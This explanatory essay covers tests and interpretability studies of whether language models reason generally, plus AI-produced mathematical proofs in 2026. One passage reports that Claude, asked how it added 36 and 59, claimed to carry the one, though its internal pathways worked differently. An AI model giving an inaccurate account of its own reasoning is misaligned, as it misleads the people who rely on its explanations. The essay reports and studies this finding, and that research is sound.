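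The leading models of late 2026 have not been tested as directly on problems changed to require a different method. The closest substitute is Chollet's series of ARC-AGI tests. In the first two versions, each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

Scores on the first version of the ARC benchmark stayed low for years. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best competition score rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent that year. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), some successful systems trained on the examples in each puzzle while solving it. The second version requires solvers to combine rules in more complex ways. In May 2025, o3 scored 53 per cent on the first version but 3 per cent on the second. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) advises treating any score below 5 per cent as noise.

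The third version replaces the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, remember what happened and work out the goal. The scoring was designed to compare how efficiently people and AI systems use their actions, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve every game when the benchmark launched that month, while leading models scored under 1 per cent.

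| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Leading models | Under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

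The November scores for GPT-6.2 Astra come from ARC Prize, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Mowshowitz gives Claude's score in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra scored almost 30 points more when the setup was adapted to it. A setup is the software between the model and the game, and it can determine how the model sees the screen and what it keeps from earlier turns. If the adapted version only let the model keep its notes, the model already had the ability but couldn't show it on the standard setup. If the adaptation included advice on how to explore such games, part of the credit belongs to the people who wrote that advice. There is no such doubt about the scores of 79 and 70.3 per cent, which came from the standard setup.

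Practice is harder to rule out, since developers may have trained their models on thousands of similar puzzles or games. But practice could not supply the answers here as it did when Llama learned Alice's puzzle, because the games differ in their rules and goals, which players must discover by acting and watching what happens. A model that scores 79 per cent has at least learned how to work out unfamiliar rules within a familiar kind of game. That is more than filling new numbers into a template, and it contradicts the claim that language models can only repeat methods stored for particular problems.

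It is less clear how far this ability extends beyond games of that kind. Models scored near zero on each new version of the test at first, even if they had done well on the previous one, and scored high only after developers had months to work on it. A model with fully general reasoning should have done better on its first attempt. This pattern is consistent with both the gradual view, in which ability spreads outwards from familiar tasks, and Chollet's complaint that models need too much practice. Testers could distinguish between the two by giving the models of late 2026 a new kind of puzzle on the day it is released, before anyone has trained on it.

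## Whether models hold an internal model of the world

A model that solves one version of a problem and fails on another may lack some of the knowledge it needs, or it may fail to use knowledge it has. Test scores seldom distinguish the two. According to *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026), most tests with altered problems leave it unclear whether a model fails at the central operation or at surrounding skills, such as resolving an ambiguity or ignoring a distraction.

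Researchers therefore also look inside models for a world model, an internal representation that tracks the state and rules of what the text describes. In the problem about Nadia's rolls, a world model would represent the number of rolls, which would drop by 30 however the text described the sale.

### How researchers look for one

Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to read some quantity from a model's internal activity, as Allen-Zhu and Li did with facts about invented people. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activity and see whether the output changes to match. They can also test the model in situations that were not in its training data, where memorised responses should help little.

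*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes an imaginary animal that follows a game of Othello and calls out moves, nearly all of them legal. Someone finds two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the board. Finding the seeds is like successfully probing a model's internal state. If swapping one seed for another changed the animal's next call, that would show it relied on the grid.

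Checking only whether a model's next move is legal is a weak test. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, and continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes legal moves in more than 99 per cent of positions because a column is rarely full.

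### A board inside a network

In Othello, players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over any opposing discs trapped between their own. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs across the board, which keep changing. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, and the moves Othello-GPT produced were almost always legal.

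Fairly complex probes could read the state of the board from the network's activity, but linear probes did badly when they were trained to label discs as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network records whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, so the way it represents a black disc changes with every move. Linear probes trained to label discs as "mine" or "yours" were more than 99 per cent accurate, according to *From Tokens to States* (2026). A probe can therefore fail because researchers looked for the right information in the wrong form.

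Both studies also edited the network's internal activity to represent a different board, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that the predicted moves changed to match. This is strong evidence that Othello-GPT used its internal board to predict moves, at least in the positions tested.

The network's internal board may be incomplete, however. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained other Othello networks further to write out the whole board. The networks often got squares wrong, but the boards they wrote usually allowed the same moves as the real ones. The networks had kept "enough of" the board to choose a legal move.

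The training games mattered too. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues forced the two original Othello networks to continue from legal moves they had not chosen. The network trained on artificially generated games still played almost perfectly, but the one trained on championship games failed immediately, although the two had scored similarly on the usual tests. A possible reason is that expert players avoid many positions that a random player would reach.

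### Steps inside a language model

Othello-GPT handles only Othello. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined a general language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model from "features", components that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features influenced which. They then checked the result by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

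Given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude correctly answered "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model had used Texas as an intermediate step, although it also had a shortcut that led straight from Dallas to Austin.

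To add 36 and 59, Claude used two pathways at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95. If the true sum is within 4 of the estimate, it is the only number that close with the right last digit. A worse estimate could produce an answer that is wrong by 10. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

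The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in quite different texts. In one, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The feature helped it add 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, and get 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which a stored answer to "36 + 59" could not explain.

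The most relevant result for rewording concerns translation. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had identified as shared between languages, 20 were active in all three cases. Replacing the feature group for "opposite" with the one for "synonym" made the model give a synonym in every language. Across a wider range of texts, translations shared more features in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. Translation changes nearly every word, so these results suggest that part of the model responds to meaning rather than phrasing, and that this part grows with scale, as the gradual view predicts.

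These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even for those it captures only a small part of what the model does.

### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found something similar to Claude's two pathways in four open-weight models with 6 to 70 billion weights. When a model calculates 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and another may respond because the first number is even. Each such neuron makes some answers slightly more likely, and 158 gets the most support overall.

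The researchers could match 91 per cent of the most important neurons in Llama3-8B to a rule of this kind. Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the calculations it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. The remaining rules often still produced the right answer. When the model made mistakes, it was because the applicable rules gave the right answer too little support, not because there were too few of them.

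Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and place it between memorisation and a true algorithm. The small network that learned to add modulo 113 eventually replaced its memorised answers with one general method. But in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published versions from throughout its training, the narrow rules built up gradually and no general method replaced them. All four models read numbers of up to three digits as single tokens, and the researchers note that a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

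A collection of narrow rules can handle many problems and still have gaps. Changing the names in a problem should not affect the result, because no rule mentions names, but the rules may fail on particular numbers for no reason that a person would recognise.

### An impossible map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tested for gaps of this kind by training networks on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-west". The real map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Some networks learned from the shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest after street lengths had been randomly altered, and some from random wandering.

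Nearly every turn the networks gave was legal, and the one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time. But when the researchers drew a map from the routes produced by the network trained on random wandering, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they instead added random errors to correct routes, at the same rate as the network made errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

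The main test used pairs of routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The same turns are possible after either route, so a network with a proper map should treat the two alike. Another test forced the networks to take random detours.

| Training routes | Intersections readable from internal activity | Pairs treated alike | Valid routes without detours | With 1% of turns changed | With 10% changed | With 75% changed |
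|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 17.1% | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 99.6% | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The networks that were best at finding the shortest route handled detours worst. The wandering network was trained on 91 million routes and the shortest-route network on only 2.9 million, but the amount of training data alone doesn't explain the difference, because the network in the middle row was trained on 31 million routes and did no better than the one trained on 2.9 million.

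The test on pairs is very strict, because a pair fails if the network accepts even one continuation after the first route but rejects it after the second. If the researchers try 30 continuations and the network has a 2.3 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting each, about half of all pairs will fail (0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.5).

The first column of figures comes from *World Modeling in Transformers* by Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), who examined the networks' internal activity two years later. They counted an intersection as readable if they could identify it from that activity at least 90 per cent of the time. By this measure, the two networks trained on shortest routes did lack a map, but the wandering network had an almost complete one. The wandering network also used its map. When the researchers edited its internal position to put the taxi at a different intersection, one move from the destination,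 it usually chose the right move from there.

This network made errors because it sometimes confused the current intersection with another. It stores thousands of intersections in a small space, so their representations overlap. On long rides that are still far from their destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the signal for another can become stronger. Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of the training data but 5.4 per cent of the test. Most mix-ups do no harm, because intersections with the same possible turns have similar representations.

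Beckmann and colleagues then strengthened the signal for the correct position throughout each ride. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and success on the hardest detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. More than a quarter of those detours still failed, so the weak signal explains only some of the failures. But the study shows that a strange map drawn from a network's output doesn't prove that its internal map is equally strange.

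### Orbits without gravity

Predicting well without knowing the underlying rules would matter most in science. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that also accounts for much else:

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant.

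In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions were almost perfect. They then tested what it would infer from a little new information, because scientists use theories this way. They gave it the correct force at 1 per cent of the points in our solar system and trained it to predict the rest. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should do this easily, but its predictions were poor.

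The researchers repeated the test with thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. Five samples produced five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force depend on cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three of the five left out distance altogether. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time. The five formulas don't prove that the network had learned five different laws of gravity, because a formula search will find something to fit any set of bad predictions.

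Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure partly to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own arbitrary symbol. The network had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places, and it never learned this accurately enough to work out distances.

Liu and colleagues gave their network ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. When the network could see 100 earlier positions, it represented the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. When it could see only two, this was reversed. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, since over a short time Δ*t*

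next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²

and the force determines the acceleration.

The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions, so training for accuracy alone did not favor Newton's account. This network did have a world model, because its ellipses are correct, but they only help with questions about orbits. Because all the planets orbited the same sun, the experiment doesn't show that a network could discover the role of mass. Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions because they already knew what Newton's law requires. Researchers studying an unknown law couldn't choose the settings or the probe this way.

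### Stating a rule and using it

Vafa and colleagues also tried a small version of their test on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most of the answers were poor. Newton's law certainly appears many times in the models' training data, but the prompt called the numbers "outcomes" and did not mention force, so the models first had to infer that the law applied.

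*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, examines this gap between stating a rule and using it. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and then completes a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme. The researchers argue that a correct definition is good evidence of understanding in people, because people who can give one can usually apply it, but that the same isn't true of language models. The main criticism is that people also often fail to apply rules they can state. Many pupils break grammar rules that they can state, and we normally say that they understand the rules imperfectly, not that they only appear to understand them.

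Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) offer a possible cause in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. Their fractured-representation hypothesis is that standard training splits knowledge of one thing into many separate pieces and mixes it with knowledge of unrelated things. They compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. People evolved the first by repeatedly choosing pictures they liked, and changing one of its weights could open or close the skull's mouth. The second learned the picture through standard training, and similar changes distorted the picture.

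Critics can reply that a network doesn't need a general concept of a mouth to draw a single picture. A language model has to predict sentences about many different mouths, so it would benefit from reusing what it has learned. Claude used the same addition feature for sums and journal volumes, which shows that at least some knowledge in language models isn't fractured in this way.

### Linking the inside to reworded problems

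*Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) looked inside three models with 7 or 8 billion weights as they answered 677 pairs of school problems. The second version changed the names in about half of the pairs and the number format in the rest, for example "5 dollars" instead of "$5". The researchers counted how often a right answer became wrong.

| Model | New names | New number format | Failures repaired by copying in activity from the original problem |
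|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 |

These rates don't include wrong answers that became right, which would offset some of the losses. In the tests by Mirzadeh and colleagues, new names and numbers hardly changed Llama-3-8B's score of about 74 per cent. If the model started from the same score in this study, about nine tenths of its wrong answers would have to become right to offset a loss of 23.5 points. That is hard to believe, so the prompt or the marking probably caused some of the failures.

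In all three models, the processing of the original and reworded problems diverged at an earlier layer when the answer went wrong than when it stayed right. The last column shows the effect of replacing the activity at the altered words with activity from the original problem. In Llama this usually restored the right answer, so the fault was confined to a small part of the processing. In the other two models it was spread too widely to repair this way. Models with similar scores can therefore fail for quite different internal reasons. Han and colleagues' best internal warning sign predicted failures only moderately well, with a score of at most 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

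Researchers don't know whether larger models fail in the same ways. Some findings seem to carry over from small models. Nikankin and colleagues found narrow arithmetic rules in models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and Claude 3.5 Haiku added numbers in much the same way. The taxi and orbit results are harder to apply to the leading models of 2026, because they came from networks trained on one kind of data, and the choice of that data largely determined whether a map formed. Leading models have far more varied training and can write out their steps, so they don't have to rely on the arithmetic they can do in a single pass. Their high scores on the ARC Prize Foundation's unfamiliar games suggest that they can build a working model of new rules as they play, but the scores don't show what that model is like inside.

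### Accurate parts without a reliable whole

A model may represent many parts of a subject accurately without connecting them coherently. We would expect such a model to handle most rewordings, because they stay within the parts it represents accurately, but to fail occasionally on ones that look no harder to a person. GPT-4's uneven results on the puzzle about Alice's brother are an example.

A seating puzzle in the 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues shows the same thing more directly. With three people in three seats, "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" describes the same arrangement as "B is in seat 2 and C is in seat 3". GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seatings, it treated them alike only 21 per cent of the time. This test is as strict as the one on taxi routes, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

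Beckmann and colleagues' wandering network would produce similar odd failures, even though its map was nearly complete. The two cases differ in whether help works. If a model has the knowledge but fails to use it, a hint, a few examples or another attempt should often be enough. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that examples can get a model to use a representation it has already formed from the prompt. GPT-4's addition in base 9, which improved greatly with solved examples, fits this pattern. The school problems with irrelevant clauses fit it less well. Solved examples didn't teach those models to ignore such clauses, so the models may have lacked the knowledge.

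## How new the AI-made results in mathematics are

Open problems seem to test the pattern-matching view more directly than altered school problems do, because a model can't copy a solution that nobody has found. But a list of open problems may include some that people solved long ago, and this led to a mistaken claim of new results in October 2025.

### Old solutions to open problems

GPT-5 found existing papers that solved ten Erdős problems, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. The mathematician Mark Sellke posted that the problems were "listed as open", but OpenAI's Kevin Weil then claimed, less carefully, that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists them, called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted his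 post.

GPT-5 was still useful because it found papers that Bloom had missed. But finding a proof in the literature doesn't show that a model can produce one.

Two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, made a similar mistake that Christmas, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts. They posted GPT-5.2's solution to Problem 333 and then learned that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. On 4 January 2026 they had a solution to Problem 728, which concerns divisibility, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. The same month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported that, of 700 problems from Bloom's list, its system had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

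These early successes were modest. In January the mathematician Daniel Litt put the models at "about the level of a contest problem", a judgement The Algorithmic Bridge considers obsolete by May. That month, Gowers (2026) reported in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* that the model had produced PhD-level research in about an hour with no serious mathematical help.

### Points at equal distances

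On 20 May, OpenAI announced its disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture is about how many pairs of *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

Erdős used a square grid. Moving 1 step across and 2 up, or 2 across and 1 down, covers a distance of √5 steps, and there are eight such moves. If we call that distance one unit, every point away from the edge has eight neighbours at unit distance. Some other distances give more neighbours.

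| Square of the distance | Distance in grid steps | Neighbours at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 8 |
| 65 = 5 × 13 | 8.1 | 16 |
| 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17 | 33.2 | 32 |
| 32,045 = 5 × 13 × 17 × 29 | 179.0 | 64 |

The number of neighbours doubles because each of these primes splits into two factors if one allows *i*, the square root of −1. For example, 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Each prime therefore adds a choice between two factors, but it also makes the distance longer, so the grid has to be bigger. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than this grid, and that the number of pairs could never exceed *n*^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

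OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, for infinitely many values of *n* and some fixed δ above zero. It replaced the numbers *a* + *bi* with larger number systems from algebraic number theory, which offer many more choices of this kind. The gain appears only with enormous numbers of points. If δ were 0.01, giving each point ten times as many neighbours would take 10¹⁰⁰ times as many points. With Erdős's grid, the factor needed keeps growing as the grid gets larger, so the new arrangements eventually have more pairs.

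This was a new combination of old ideas, since number theorists already knew these systems well. Gowers wrote in a companion paper that he would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted it. The model also went against the opinion of most mathematicians, who wrongly believed that Erdős was right. GPT-4, by contrast, had tended towards the more familiar answer when it decoded ciphers.

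People could also understand and use the proof. Mathematicians improved the result within weeks, and Bloom and three others used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

### The results from August to November

OpenAI announced ten more results on 1 August. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) recognised one of them as a problem he had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson lists several of the others. More results followed in each of the next three months. The table gives the best-known results after May and sorts them by whether the answer is mainly an object with a surprising property or a general theorem.

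| Date in 2026 | Result | What it says | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| By early August | Jacobian conjecture is false | A polynomial map can pass a standard test for having an inverse and still have none | Counterexample |
| 1 August | A non-sofic group | Shuffles of finite sets can't closely imitate every infinite group | Example |
| 1 August | Multicolour Ramsey numbers | With *k* colours, one can join more than *c*ᵏ points without a one-coloured triangle, for any *c* and large enough *k* | Example |
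| 1 August | Closest Vector Problem | Finding even roughly the nearest point in a many-dimensional lattice is NP-hard | Theorem |
| 23 August | Six-dimensional sphere | Coordinates made of complex numbers can cover it consistently | Example |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes equations | The equations for fluids can produce infinite speeds | Example |
| 6 October | Unique Games Conjecture | Many optimisation problems are NP-hard even to approximate well | Theorem |
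| 6 October | L = BPL | Random choices add no power to a computer with very little memory | Theorem |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | The primes are spread about as evenly as they could be | Theorem |
| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP | No small algebraic circuit can calculate a certain function of a table of numbers | Theorem |

A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would also give efficient methods for solving every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

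Some of these answers are much easier to check than others. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps such as (*x*, *y*) → (*x*, *y* + *x*²), whose inverse is (*x*, *y*) → (*x*, *y* − *x*²). The standard test for an inverse is to calculate the Jacobian determinant, which is 1 for this map. The conjecture was that any polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero has a polynomial inverse. Confirming a counterexample only requires calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. The Riemann hypothesis has no such short check because it is a claim about infinitely many cases.

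### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

If each whole number *x* had a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, we would expect about 78,627 primes up to a million. There are 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the gap between the expected and actual counts never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, and the square root of a million is 1,000. Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis as the claim that certain points, called the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, all lie on one line.

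In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Claude had built on earlier research by people. In October, an AI proof showed that no zero is more than 3/8 from the line. Before that, mathematicians could only rule out distances of 1/2 or more. Aaronson notes that the October result already had most of the full hypothesis's consequences for number theory.

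Levent Alpöge released the full proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. According to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), Alpöge said that he had set the direction and that Claude had proposed the crucial chain of "theta lifts", an established way of turning one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. On this account, Claude contributed a central idea, which was a new use of a known technique.

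The rest of the proof also seems to depend on a lot of existing theory. On the day of the release, Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof appeared to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large set of conjectured links between branches of mathematics. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. These were first impressions, formed before anyone had read the whole proof, which may also contain new methods.

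The proof's correctness is much less uncertain. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the vetted statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Claude wrote one of these checkers, but outside contributors provided others.

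People chose nearly all the problems that AI solved in 2026, and had often worked on them for decades. They also steered the models to very different degrees. Alpöge guided Claude for months, while most of the results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to a report in Quanta Magazine that Torres summarises. Barreto and Price's steering fell between these two. They had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they presented the problem as easier.

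### A dispute over who had the idea

The results on fluids show how hard it can be to divide the credit. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves, and the Euler equations leave out its internal friction. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", or reach infinite speed in a finite time.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to build such flows. Tao (2026) explains that they start with an existing flow and add a small, local, rapidly varying ripple. The flow makes the ripple grow exponentially, while the ripple barely affects the flow. Once the ripple is strong enough to dominate, it can amplify an even finer one, and so on. If each stage takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many stages fit into a finite time, which is two seconds if the first stage takes one.

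Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could make this work for equations similar to Euler's only with an outside force that was not perfectly smooth. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, used AI to make it work with a smooth force, and for the Euler equations too. This was a substantial advance, but people had come up with the main idea before the AI work.

Buckmaster announced his and Alpöge's progress on 8 September. Hours later, OpenAI announced that its own model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of tackling the problem after learning of the method he and Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denied this. The dispute affects how we judge the result's novelty as well as who gets credit. If someone told the model which method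 to try, it had to search far less than if it found the method alone, but the finished proof would look the same either way.

The published text may not describe the proof that a computer has checked. According to Torres's summary, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, shows that OpenAI's written argument does not correspond to its Lean proof. The Lean proof can establish the result, but readers can't rely on the written version to learn what idea the model used. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved with heavy use of AI that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without any outside force.

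### A new construction for Unique Games

The strongest evidence for a new method comes from the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In one form of the underlying problem, the task is to give each variable a value from 0 to *k* − 1. Each rule fixes the difference between two variables, such as *x* − *y* = 3, with counting returning to 0 after *k* − 1. If all the rules can be satisfied at once, the problem is easy, because choosing one value determines the next, and so on.

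The problem seems to become much harder when a few rules conflict. Suppose that in some lists 99 per cent of the rules can be satisfied at once, while in others no more than 1 per cent can. The conjecture is that, if *k* is large enough, even telling these two kinds of list apart is NP-hard.

This has consequences for many practical-looking problems. One is to divide the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between the groups. An algorithm from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that guaranteeing more is NP-hard.

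People had made progress on the Unique Games Conjecture before the AI proof. In 2018, Khot and two colleagues completed the proof of a weaker version, the 2-to-2 Games Theorem. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone of their own in October as rumours of an AI proof spread. OpenAI's full proof came out on 6 October with more than 370 other results.

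The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026), who is married to Moshkovitz, quotes Moshkovitz's messages about the AI-made proof. Moshkovitz wrote that it "feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics" and complained that it cited earlier work without explaining the relevance, but also said that it invents a completely new construction.

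Moshkovitz is an expert and was well placed to recognise a familiar approach, but this judgement was a first reaction, made within a day of the release, when hardly anyone had understood the proof. The construction may turn out to resemble something in a neighbouring field, as the unit distance proof did. If it doesn't, the model produced a method that was not in its training data in any form an expert would recognise.

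### What Gowers thought models were good at

In August, before most of these theorems, Gowers noticed that nearly all the most famous problems AI had solved involved examples or counterexamples. One plausible reason is that a model looking for a counterexample to an inequality can write a program to search for one, as Litt pointed out in an interview with the research group Epoch AI. He added that for some conjectures in geometry, there is probably no such program.

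Gowers found it surprisingly difficult to say what the hypothesis means. Defining a counterexample by its logical form, as a proof that something exists, would include too much. For example, a theorem by Ivan Vinogradov says that there exists a number *N* such that every odd number above *N* is the sum of three primes. Nobody thinks of *N* as an example, because the hard part is finding the primes.

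Most proofs also involve looking for something that exists. To show that stretching can't turn the surface of a doughnut into a sphere, a mathematician looks for a property that stretching preserves and that only one of the two shapes has. Someone proving a theorem step by step may look for a stronger statement that is easier to carry from one step to the next. So there is no obvious reason for a model to be good at finding examples but bad at finding proofs.

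Expectations also matter, because we tend to call something a counterexample only if people had good reason to expect the opposite. Few experts firmly believed that every group was sofic. Gowers had once worked on the multicolour Ramsey problem and had weakly expected the answer that OpenAI found. With two colours, one can join every pair of five points without a one-coloured triangle by drawing the sides of a pentagon in one colour and its diagonals in the other. Repeating this construction gives 5ᵏ points with 2*k* colours, and Gowers had looked for a way to handle more points with the same number of colours.

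His explanation was that models know an enormous amount of mathematics and can keep trying after many failures. This suits problems that can be solved by trying many ideas, "not necessarily particularly novel", until one works. He noted that an AI solution often amazed experts at first, but they then decided that a specialist with the right small hint could have found it.

Gowers thought people still had an advantage where success depends on seeing early which ideas are worth pursuing. He calls this having a "nose" for progress. If a proof takes 20 steps with ten options at each, there are 10²⁰ paths, too many to search. Someone who can dismiss all but two options at each step has only about a million paths left. When Gowers discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it repeatedly told him that it had reduced his question to a much narrower one, but there was no obvious progress.

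### How the later proofs bear on his analysis

Models have also produced important theorems, so the idea that they mainly find counterexamples did not last. Four of the most important results of October and November were theorems, as were two of the ten August results that Yuen singled out.

The result of 23 November is a particularly clear case. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can calculate the determinants of large tables quickly, but the best method anyone knows for the permanent of an *n* × *n* table takes about 2ⁿ steps. In the 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method using only addition and multiplication can do it in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of *n*. Anthropic published a proof, and OpenAI published another later the same day, as Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking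 wine in my kitchen*, reports. Anthropic showed that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as

exp(*c* (log *n*)^(4/3))

for some constant *c*. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both grow faster than any fixed power of *n* and much more slowly than 2ⁿ. A result of this kind rules out every possible small circuit, so a model can't establish it by searching for one unusual object and measuring it.

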